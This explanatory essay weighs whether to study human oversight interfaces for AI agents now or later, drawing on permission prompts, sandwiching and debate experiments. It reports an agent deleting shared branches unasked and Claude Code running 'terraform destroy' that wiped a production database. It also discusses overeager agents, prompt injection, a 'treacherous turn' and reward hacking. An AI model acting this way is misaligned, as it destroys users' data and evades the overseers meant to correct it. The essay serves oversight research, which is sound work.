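# Whether to study human oversight interfaces now or wait for more capable AI systems

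## What oversight interfaces are and what the disagreement is about

An oversight interface is what a person sees and operates to check, correct or stop an AI system. Common kinds are approval prompts, activity logs, plan previews and review screens. Researchers study how people use them, which errors people miss and which designs help. They disagree about how useful this work will be in the long run. Some expect it to help people supervise AI systems far stronger than today's, and others think it is premature.

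Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has a typical interface of this sort. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool edits files and runs commands. When it reaches a command that needs the developer's consent, it stops and displays a box. In the example in the tool's documentation, the box has the heading "Bash command", a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can say yes, say yes and skip the question for similar commands in future, let an automatic classifier do the reviewing, or say no.

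The box is a permission prompt, which an agent shows so that a person can approve or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The developer at the keyboard is the overseer, the person whose job is to notice and act on the system's errors or misconduct.

Running a test suite is rarely harmful, but other actions are harder to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. That command would look well formed in a permission prompt. Whether it is an error depends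 on what the user meant, who else needs the branches and whether anyone can restore them, and the prompt shows none of this. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), agents add this new difficulty to the old ones of permission screens, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

In February 2026 this difficulty led the developer Alexey Grigorev to lose his production database for a day. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) describes how he used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" of what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated the account as empty and started to build everything again. He saw a long list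 of new resources, found it odd and stopped the agent. He then told it to delete the duplicates, and meanwhile copied his old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with an older one listing the live infrastructure of his course platform. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this was cleaner than deleting the resources by other means. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let it go ahead. The command deleted the platform, including two and a half years of student submissions, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data 24 hours later.

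The same overseer caught one error and missed another in one evening. The error he caught was visible on his screen as a list that was much too long. The one he missed was in a file that the command was about to read, and nothing in the agent's announcement indicated it.

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve to get the job done. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote when it published the list that it did not see this in practice. People who worry about much stronger systems often have misalignment in mind, while most of the incidents that researchers can study today involve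 overeagerness or honest mistakes. Much of the disagreement is about whether practice at catching these incidents teaches anything about catching misaligned behavior.

### Before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), sort the work of overseeing an agent by when it happens.

Before the agent starts, the overseer sets limits and gives directions, which Passi and Singh call steering. The usual interface is a settings file or permissions menu, often together with a plan that the agent proposes and the overseer can correct. Claude Code, for instance, has rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the tool ask first. It checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny rule. The tool enforces these rules regardless of what the model attempts, while a written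 instruction to the model only influences what it attempts.

While the agent works, the overseer watches and can step in. Here the interface consists of permission prompts, a live view of the plan, a stop key and the action trace, a record of the agent's steps. The trace scrolls past as the agent acts, so the overseer has to work out what matters in time to intervene.

Once the agent has finished, the overseer reviews its work by looking at changed lines of code on a review screen, test results, or the stored trace. Traces get long quickly. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reviewing the work afterward is also too late to prevent irreversible actions.

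Developers combine all of these. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permissions and oversight. Of those surveyed, 50.5% constrain the agent in advance, 69.2% interrupt or redirect it during the work, and 52.3% check the result at the end. Respondents could choose several answers, and 40.2% also let agents run with little active monitoring. These figures are self-reported and may make respondents' habits look better than they are.

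*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) splits the preparatory stage in two, because the developers interviewed for it configured agents before giving them any task and worked out plans with them afterwards. The oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems is narrower, since it has to take place while the system is in use. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made this point at a 2025 seminar, reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

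### The research and its vocabulary

Most of the research comes from two neighbouring fields. Human-computer interaction researchers design interfaces and test how people use them. Human factors researchers study people who work with complex machinery, and have spent decades examining how operators in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production divide their attention and why they miss faults. In a typical experiment, two groups use different interfaces to review an AI system's outputs or requests, some of which contain errors that the experimenter planted. The experimenter measures how many planted errors each group catches, how much sound work it wrongly rejects and how long it takes. Researchers also interview people at work and analyse logs from real products.

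It is not obvious what a study of oversight interfaces should measure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person detects faulty behaviour and decides whether to override it. At the highest, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next, and a study of how well people catch errors in finished text may be weak evidence of how well they can take over from a running agent.

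Two human weaknesses come up throughout this literature. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval; Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The two need different remedies. Fewer prompts may relieve fatigue, but they would not protect an attentive developer from a plausible but wrong explanation like the one Grigorev read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's overseer is usually also its user, who has to police the agent while wanting the task finished.

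The remaining terms come mostly from AI safety research. The capability gap is how far the AI's ability at a task exceeds that of the person overseeing it. Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people, often with help from AI, judge work they could not judge alone, but authors define the term differently. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) define it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, which leaves people out of the definition.

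Engels and colleagues also quantified the gap. They treated oversight as a game between unequal players and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger side an expected score of about 91%. They then modelled a chain in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. At a gap of 400 points, the overseers succeeded in 51.7% of cases when the game was a debate, but in only 10.0% when they had to find a hidden flaw in code, and the rates fell further for stronger systems. These games cannot show whether a person with a good interface would do better or worse. *Comprehension Audits* deals more directly with human oversight, and reports no known literature on scaling it to large volumes of AI output.

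The two camps mostly argue about transfer, the extent to which a finding made with today's systems still holds for more capable ones.

### Two positions and three claims

People who favor waiting argue that the systems worth studying do not exist yet. Tools change within months, and the errors that people miss today may disappear with the next model. A system far more capable than its overseer may make very different errors. By the time such systems exist, other AI systems may do most of the checking, or better training may have reduced the need for it. Mitchell and colleagues reject this view but fairly state one version of it, which holds that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and that designs based on today's findings are designs for "a transitional state". Researchers' time is scarce, and people who favor waiting would rather spend it on problems where work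 done now is sure to be useful.

Those who would start now reply that people change more slowly than models do. They will still have limited attention and be swayed by fluent explanations when the models are different, and learning to design around these limits takes years. Irving and Askell made an early case for this work in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for collaboration with social scientists, particularly on tasks beyond the machine learning of the time. Supporters of starting now also don't expect better AI to solve the problem. Passi and Singh think a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

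The case for waiting bundles together three claims that can be true or false independently.

One argument for waiting is that the research is *premature*. On this view, researchers can't learn what they need to now because experiments with current systems can't reproduce the conditions that matter, above all a wide capability gap. The argument fails if researchers can imitate those conditions, for instance by sandwiching, in which non-experts oversee a model that knows more than they do and researchers score the results against expert judgments or known answers.

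Another claim is that the results will be *wasted*, meaning that nobody will be able to use them on more capable systems. This can happen even to a well-timed, well-run study. In 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code on several of its subscription plans, so a finding that holds only for manual prompts now applies to fewer people. Conversely, a study done too early to answer its own question may still produce a useful test procedure or record of failed designs.

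The last is that *waiting does little harm*. This depends on how much damage weak oversight does in the meantime, how long it takes to build up expertise and how much warning people will have before they need it. Someone who agrees that today's experiments reveal almost nothing about superhuman systems can still oppose waiting, because developers are losing databases now. It is also possible to expect findings to transfer well and still prefer to wait, in the belief that AI assistants will soon make the same studies much faster to run.

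### What would count as evidence

The most direct test is whether a finding still holds when the model changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the people, task, organisation and AI system for which each trial's result should hold, and that readers treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. Salerno and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own survey because the tools change quickly.

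The obvious next step is to repeat studies on newer models, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) did in part. The paper classified the ways in which chatbot conversations go wrong without the user noticing, then tested whether these types were artefacts of older models. Four more recent models answered real user queries, and the distribution of failures was similar across them. But the test covered only single exchanges, because simulated users might not react as people would, and many of the rarer failures appear only in longer conversations. It therefore examined how the models behaved but not how people responded, which matters most for oversight.

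A result that holds for a new model may still fail when the gap between the model's abilities and the overseer's widens. For example, it might hold across five successive models whose errors a competent developer can recognise, then fail with a sixth whose work the developer can no longer follow. Studies that vary this gap therefore deserve more weight than studies that only test a newer product.

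A research method can remain useful after its findings go out of date. If a newer agent makes last year's error-detection rate obsolete, a researcher can plant errors in the new agent's output, recruit new participants and measure the rate again. A method has lasted if other teams have reused it on later systems and it still distinguished good interfaces from bad ones.

Present harm needs a separate assessment, because a finding that won't apply to future systems may still be useful now. The relevant evidence is how often overseers let through damaging errors today, and how many of those errors a better interface would have caught. Grigorev's case shows that the second number is hard to estimate, because a prompt that named the state file might have saved his database, or he might have approved the action anyway.

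## The arguments for waiting and for starting now

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of putting off research on oversight interfaces, but several people have made parts of the case. Irving and Askell raised some of the arguments in 2019, as doubts about their own call for experiments on people. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did the same in 2021, when she proposed that researchers practise supervising models that outperform their supervisors at a single task. Cotra's readers added other objections, and recent measurements of AI progress support several of these arguments.

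### Five reasons to wait, and the replies

Nobody knows what form a far more capable system will take. A study of permission prompts assumes an agent that takes one action at a time and a person who can read each action. Either assumption could fail for a system that runs as a thousand cooperating agents, or one that delivers a finished design with no steps a person could follow. Irving and Askell conceded that future methods for aligning AI might look very different from those of 2019. One reader of Cotra's proposal argued that settling the details before knowing what is being built wastes research time, and that the waste is worse when time is short.

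Irving and Askell answered this argument: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They expected lessons about getting good judgments from people to carry over in part, even if another method replaced the one they studied. This reasoning applies well to findings about people, such as how long a reviewer stays attentive, but less well to findings about designs. A layout that helps someone read forty commands may be useless to the same person reading one summary of forty thousand.

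Even if the form stays the same, a new model makes different mistakes, and findings about the old ones go out of date. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and the estimate for it was about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A study of the errors people missed in Opus 4.5's work might still have been recruiting participants when Opus 4.6 was released.

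The best reply is to aim for results that will still hold when models change. Irving and Askell doubted that an absolute result, such as 90% confidence that one form of questioning leads to the truth, would hold for advanced systems. They had more hope for relative results, where one form reliably works better than another. For interfaces, that would mean the better of two review screens stays better after a new model arrives, even if people catch far fewer errors with both. They had no evidence for this, and it could easily fail. A screen that highlights suspicious steps loses its advantage once the model's mistakes stop looking suspicious. Reusable test procedures are more likely to stay useful.

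AI systems may take over oversight from people entirely. In Claude Code, a classifier already reviews many actions that developers used to approve, and in the chain that Engels and colleagues modelled, AI systems oversee one another at every link. If oversight is heading that way, research on what human overseers see will become less useful as their job disappears.

But someone still has to decide whether to trust the AI overseer, and that person also works through an interface. People would then review the alerts that the overseer passes on, samples of its past decisions, and cases where two overseers disagree. Human judgment also matters earlier, in training. Irving and Askell were most interested in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, so that training rewards whatever persuades people. They suspected that debate would help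 a strong judge reach answers the judge could not reach alone, but would amplify a weak judge's biases. The method would then fail with judges below some threshold of ability, and Irving and Askell did not know whether most people are above it. They called this model only an intuition. If this model is right, AI overseers trained on human verdicts inherit the judges' weaknesses. The argument for waiting still counts against studies of how people approve single actions.

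Stronger AI could also reduce the work involved in the research. A team that waits two years might have AI systems design the experiments, write the software and analyse the results. Work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides some support for this. After reading one of its reports, Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. Designing a good test is harder to automate. METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task close to designing an oversight study, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If that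 trend continues, teams that wait may get competent help fairly soon.

But making studies easier to design would not speed up the slow part of the work, which is running them. A study of how attention declines over a month of approvals takes a month, however good the research assistant is. Also, an AI system that can design trustworthy tests of human oversight probably needs human oversight itself, so somebody has to check its designs. People with experience designing such tests will do that better.

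The last argument is that good researchers are scarce and could do more valuable work elsewhere. In a comment on a draft of Cotra's proposal, Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said that research on making language models transparent was the most valuable direction within standard machine learning. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky also had more hope for studying a model's internals than for applying pressure from outside.

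These projects mostly need different people, though. Irving and Askell thought that a machine learning background was not enough for running experiments on people, and appealed to psychologists, economists and political scientists. Morris (2025), in *HCI for AGI*, likewise sees a critical role for researchers in human-computer interaction as AI becomes more general. A psychologist who spends a year on review screens takes little away from research on neural networks. But both kinds of project compete for money, participants and access to unreleased models. Cotra also pointed out that the first people in a nearly empty field make it easier for others to follow. Without them, newcomers have no mentors and experienced researchers have nobody to hire.

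### The timing argument in numbers

Measurements of AI progress can make the worry about findings going out of date more exact. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the time horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/T) over a study lasting m months. At the reported rate, a 12-month study spans 12 / 3.6 = 3.3 doublings, or about a tenfold change, while a 4-month study spans 1.1 doublings, or slightly more than a twofold change.

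Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If a team starts a year-long study today of how people review work of that length, and the trend continues, agents will be able to complete jobs of about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by the time the results appear.

The growth rate looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the 3.6-month figure were off by up to 10% in either direction, growth over a year would be between eightfold and thirteenfold. The check did not test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

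The effect of a tenfold change on an overseer is much less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon also measures only the model, while the capability gap depends on the overseer too. The fast growth may be partly confined to certain kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Overseers matter most where no such check exists, and METR found models weaker on tasks that call for judgment. A finding about how people review research advice may therefore stay valid longer than one about how they review code.

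The same arithmetic is also an argument against waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that the systems people most need to prepare for arrive when the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours. The table shows how long those doublings would take at the current pace and at three earlier ones from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

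| Doubling time | Growth during a 4-month study | Growth during a 12-month study | Time until a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days (longer-run figure) | 1.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 43 months |
| 185 days (2024) | 1.6-fold | 3.9-fold | 38 months |
| 135 days (2025) | 1.9-fold | 6.5-fold | 28 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 2.2-fold | 10-fold | 22 months |

At the longer-run pace, someone could wait a year, run a year-long study and still have 19 months to use the results. At the current pace, the same plan finishes about two months late. The starting figure of 27 hours is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which here adds or subtracts about four months.

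Waiting for a more realistic model to study leaves less time to act on the findings. If time horizons keep growing at the current pace, researchers who want a model with at least a tenth of the time horizon of the system that matters cannot start until 12 months before that system arrives. A year-long study would then finish just as people needed the results. Researchers who want at least half the time horizon would have only 3.6 months.

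Progress may also speed up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the 22 months in the table would shrink to 11, and even a year-long study that began today would end too late.

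The speed of AI progress is therefore a stronger argument for short studies than for either waiting or starting now. If a team builds a test once and can rerun it on each new model within a month, the time horizon grows by only about a fifth during each rerun.

### The case for starting

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that many plans for aligning AI depend on people giving good answers to questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do. In 2019 the relevant experiments looked impossible, because AI systems could not hold a serious argument in ordinary language, and human weaknesses might show up only in realistic discussions. Irving and Askell proposed that people play the part of the AI, so that research on people would not have to wait for more capable AI.

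Human-computer interaction researchers use a similar method, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person acts as the machine, though Irving and Askell would have told participants about the substitution. To study debate, they wanted two human experts, one of them lying, to argue before a judge who knew less than they did. The experimenters, but not the judge, would know the right answer. The judge would need to be able to check a few facts, but should not be able to identify the liar by hesitation or tone of voice. An interface study could use the same design, with a skilled programmer playing a dishonest agent and a less skilled one reviewing the action trace. Researchers have since run experiments with people in both roles, and with real models.

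The paper gives nearly as much space to doubts as to reasons for optimism. The most serious risk it describes is that an experiment could make a method look sound when it in fact fails. People may lie poorly because they lack practice or dislike lying, so honesty could win in the laboratory for reasons that would not apply to a trained AI. The requirements for the experiments also conflict. A task has to be hard enough to be interesting but still have a known answer, and experts in the subject may not be good at misleading people. The paper calls it "a hard ask" for results from human players to carry over to future AI, and treats this problem as unavoidable because the future systems do not exist yet.

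They needed experiments only to narrow the choice of methods, not to find the best one, so that researchers could test a short list once the machines were ready. They could also change the conditions in ways that most social scientists can't, by training the judges, dismissing poor ones or ruling out kinds of question that people answer badly. And they thought a negative result might be more believable than a positive one. Alignment gets harder as systems improve, so a method that fails in an easy setting is unlikely to succeed in a hard one. The same should often be true of interfaces. If reviewers using an interface miss a current agent's crude errors, there is little reason to expect them to catch a later agent's subtler ones. A good result with a current agent is much weaker evidence that the interface will work with later ones.

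Part of the argument is dated, because AI systems can now debate in ordinary language and researchers no longer need people to play the part of 2026-level AI. Researchers might still want people to imitate behaviour that current models do not show, such as a skilled and sustained attempt to mislead a particular reviewer. Irving and Askell's remark about scale is less dated. They thought training an advanced system on human judgments might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions, and that researchers from different fields should start learning to work together well before then.

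Cotra's proposal two years later used real models. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It was trained on enough text about illness to give better health advice than many people on internet forums, but it did not tend to give the best advice it could. She called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning better than some group of people at one task, and suggested sandwiching as a way to draw out their full ability. For example, people who can't program might supervise a coding model, and researchers would compare the results with the work of expert engineers. The non-experts could get help from models that explain technical terms, from breaking problems into smaller pieces, or from better training.

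She expected researchers to learn practical details that theory leaves out, such as whom to choose as judges, how to train them, what exactly to ask and how to combine their answers, and to develop tools for doing all this quickly. She also expected better AI assistance in the years before much stronger systems arrive, and thought researchers might discover or confirm a lasting solution. Her reasoning reflected a general preference for practising what one eventually has to do well. If serious problems first appear while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, researchers have time to study them calmly.

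The practical knowledge is the part of this closest to interface research. Choosing judges, training them and wording their questions are much of what an oversight study tests, although Cotra was thinking more about how to train models than about how to supervise an agent at work.

Cotra was very uncertain whether the work would help against a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during testing and causes harm once it can get away with it. She admitted that her list of projects was not designed to uncover such behaviour, but she expected milder versions to appear first and give researchers something to study. She thought researchers would eventually gain most of the practical knowledge without a special effort, so the benefit of making one was getting that knowledge sooner and in better shape. Sandwiching also stops working once a model is better than every expert, because nobody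 can then score its work. She started from the assumption that techniques that had worked across several subjects and skill levels would probably keep working just beyond that point. Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to fund such projects, and she told readers that it was not seeking applications.

### The objections to Cotra

The alignment researcher John Wentworth called any version of the project that measures success entirely by human feedback "completely and totally doomed". People reward what looks good to them, so a model trained on their approval learns to produce things that look good, whether or not they are. Wentworth thought the failures would be hard to notice because these versions would also produce the most impressive demonstrations. He gave the example of a person who asks an AI to design a fusion power generator and does not think to ask whether someone could turn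 the design into a bomb.

He made an exception for sandwiching, which he found the most promising part of the proposal, provided that the experts contribute nothing to the training. He still saw an 80% chance that nobody would solve it in a way that works across subjects without major conceptual progress, though he expected failed attempts to bring some of that progress. Cotra agreed that the experts should be kept out and said she should have stressed it more. She also agreed that work that only looks good was a major problem, but thought a working sandwiching method would impress machine learning researchers more than plain human feedback would. Because so few people had tried, she thought nobody could yet say whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard.

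Wentworth answered that people had been trying for centuries. When a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who does not know the business, the contract is usually worse than one drafted by an owner who understands both. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested giving the non-expert more time, since an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. This is impractical with people alone, but they might achieve something similar with AI help.

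Wentworth's objection applies to interface studies that ask users whether they felt in control, or that count a fast approval as a success. Planting errors avoids much of this problem, because the experimenter knows the right answer whatever the participants think. But it does not help with faults nobody thought of, such as a generator that could be turned into a bomb, because the experimenter will not know to plant them.

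Hubinger worried about wasted effort, because getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a great deal of engineering specific to medicine, little of which would teach anyone about alignment. He preferred that people work directly on getting the model to give truthful answers. He also thought that the practical knowledge and the better AI assistance were reasonably likely to come about anyway. Cotra replied that usefulness was only her check that researchers had chosen a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the work of turning a model into a product. She said that a call for honest models would draw people towards errors that anyone can spot, and away from cases where the model knows more than its supervisor. Hubinger accepted this point and said he felt more convinced, but he still expected "a lot of useless product engineering". Cotra partly agreed that the benefits would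 come about anyway, but estimated that without a push the work would come a couple of years later and there would be less of it.

A couple of years was a moderate delay in 2021, but at the current doubling time, AI time horizons grow a hundredfold in that period. Hubinger's worry has also become more relevant, because companies now have commercial reasons to improve the interfaces of their coding agents. A study that only makes one product's prompt quicker to read is the kind of work he was worried about.

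Yudkowsky was friendlier than Cotra had expected, and endorsed her description of his position as "cautious relative optimism". His main complaint was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking. He argued that it plainly contained medical knowledge that researchers could neither find inside it nor make it apply, and that better feedback from outside would not help them understand the model. Cotra emphasized human feedback less in her final text and welcomed work on transparency, though she doubted that tools modelled on neuroscience would work when people lack the concepts the model is using. Yudkowsky's complaint applies equally to oversight interfaces. An action trace shows what an agent did and what it wrote about its reasons, but if those written reasons do not reflect how the model reached its decision, redesigning the display will not reveal the mismatch.

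He also questioned her assumption that what works in sandwiching will keep working. Before anyone relied on it, he wanted researchers to list the conditions that held in their experiment but might not hold later. The list would cover whether the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, whether anyone had pushed it hard to find answers that people would accept, and whether the test situations resembled those in use or the AI itself would have changed the world by then. An interface study could publish the same list so that readers could see which conditions no longer held for a newer agent.

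### A rule for deciding

The arguments come down to a comparison that a funder or research team could make for any proposed study. Let B be its benefit to people who use today's systems, and C its cost, including whatever the researchers would otherwise have achieved. V is the value of having a sound finding in time for much more capable systems. The chance that a finding made now transfers to those systems is p. The chance that research begun later will supply the finding in time anyway is s. Starting now is worthwhile if

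B + p(1 − s)V > C.

The factor (1 − s) is there because an early finding adds little if a later study would have produced it in time. If B alone exceeds C, the study is worth doing even with no chance of transfer. The rule treats p and s as independent. It also leaves out the ways early work can help later work, by training researchers and producing reusable tests, and counting these would favour starting now.

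The lead time, which runs from the first experiment to a working interface with trained overseers, affects the result through s. If 22 months remain, as in the earlier illustration, a programme with a 6-month lead time can begin as late as 16 months from now, while one that needs 24 months is already late. The next table varies only the lead time, and therefore s. All its values are illustrative, with V at 100, B at 5, C at 20 and p at 0.25.

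| Lead time | Chance that later research is in time (s) | Net value of starting now | Chance of transfer needed for starting to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 | −12.5 | impossible (above 1) |
| 12 months | 0.5 | −2.5 | above 0.30 |
| 24 months | 0.1 | +7.5 | above 0.15 / 0.9 ≈ 0.17 |

Waiting is better when the lead time is short, even if findings transfer perfectly, but starting now is better when it is long, even if three in four findings fail to transfer. Two people who agree about transfer can therefore disagree about whether to start now, because one expects a new interface to take six months and the other expects two years.

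Irving and Askell's main fear is that people may go on trusting a finding that has stopped being true. If each failed transfer did 10 points of damage in this way, it would add an expected loss of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, which would cancel the whole gain in the bottom row. A team in that position would have to budget for repeating its test on newer models before anyone relied on the result.

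## Experiments in which people judge answers they could not produce

Researchers who want to know how people will oversee much stronger systems can create a smaller capability gap today and see how people cope. Most do this with question-answering tasks, because the experimenter can know the right answer when the participant does not. These experiments leave out much of what an agent's overseer has to do, but they address the capability gap more directly than most interface studies.

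### Imitating a wide gap

In the oldest version of these experiments, people play the part of the AI. Irving and Askell describe trying this on a small scale in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Two players, one honest and one lying, saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was in front of a judge who could not see it. They could draw rectangles on the hidden picture and make claims about what was inside, and at the end each could show the judge a single pixel. The honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel was enough to expose the lie.

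Irving and Askell did not trust this result, because it might depend on human limits that a trained AI would not share. If a judge asked both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, the liar would struggle, since people find it hard to lie quickly. They also staged a debate about theoretical computer science, and the layperson who sat through it believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions. Trials like these take few resources and can reveal flaws in a debate format.

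In sandwiching, the more knowledgeable party is a real model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned Cotra's proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that they have reliable answers, and experts then score the result. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method and start again, looking for one so dependable that non-experts succeed on the first attempt and the experts are no longer needed.

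Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-experts are users who want software but can neither specify it fully nor check it. Experts who had no part in producing the result judge how close it comes to what the user wanted. As Cotra noted, the design requires that some experts still be better than the model. Another limit is that the model usually has no reason to mislead anyone unless the researchers tell it to.

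Researchers can also replace the non-expert with a weaker model, a method called artificial sandwiching. An experiment that would take weeks with people then takes hours. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used an AI judge to train other models. To test a weaker judge, they switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible replies to fewer than fifty words. Extra rounds of debate helped the weakened judge more than they helped the normal one, but the weakened judge was still much easier to mislead.

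If the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by accepting whatever the stronger one says, which leaves nothing to oversee. Experimenters therefore have to create a conflict, for example by instructing one debater to argue for a false answer. A weak model also doesn't get tired or bored as a human reviewer does, so it is a poor guide to whether an interface suits people.

### A team that beat both of its members

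Bowman's team ran the first experiment of this kind with people and a language model. The model, an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, was prone to errors that current models rarely make. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant parts.

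Ten people took part, five for each task. They could chat freely with the model and reset the conversation when they suspected its earlier replies had led it into an error. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
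| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People chatting with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model did at its best on its own, and far higher than people working alone. They reported several techniques that seemed to help. On the exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before an answer, or asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question. They came to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

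The result is weaker than the table suggests. Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant on each task, because the two scored 84% and 89% without help and so did not count as non-experts. That left four people per task. The experimenters also revealed the right answer after every question, which helps people learn which techniques work but would be impossible with a system that knows more than anyone. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's weighted vote had the highest possible confidence, but about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the results did not justify relying on plain chat to oversee more capable systems.

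### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts to see how participants had achieved this. On the exam questions, participants tended to do worse in longer conversations. They averaged 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Those who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right, although resetting was one of the techniques that had seemed to help. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

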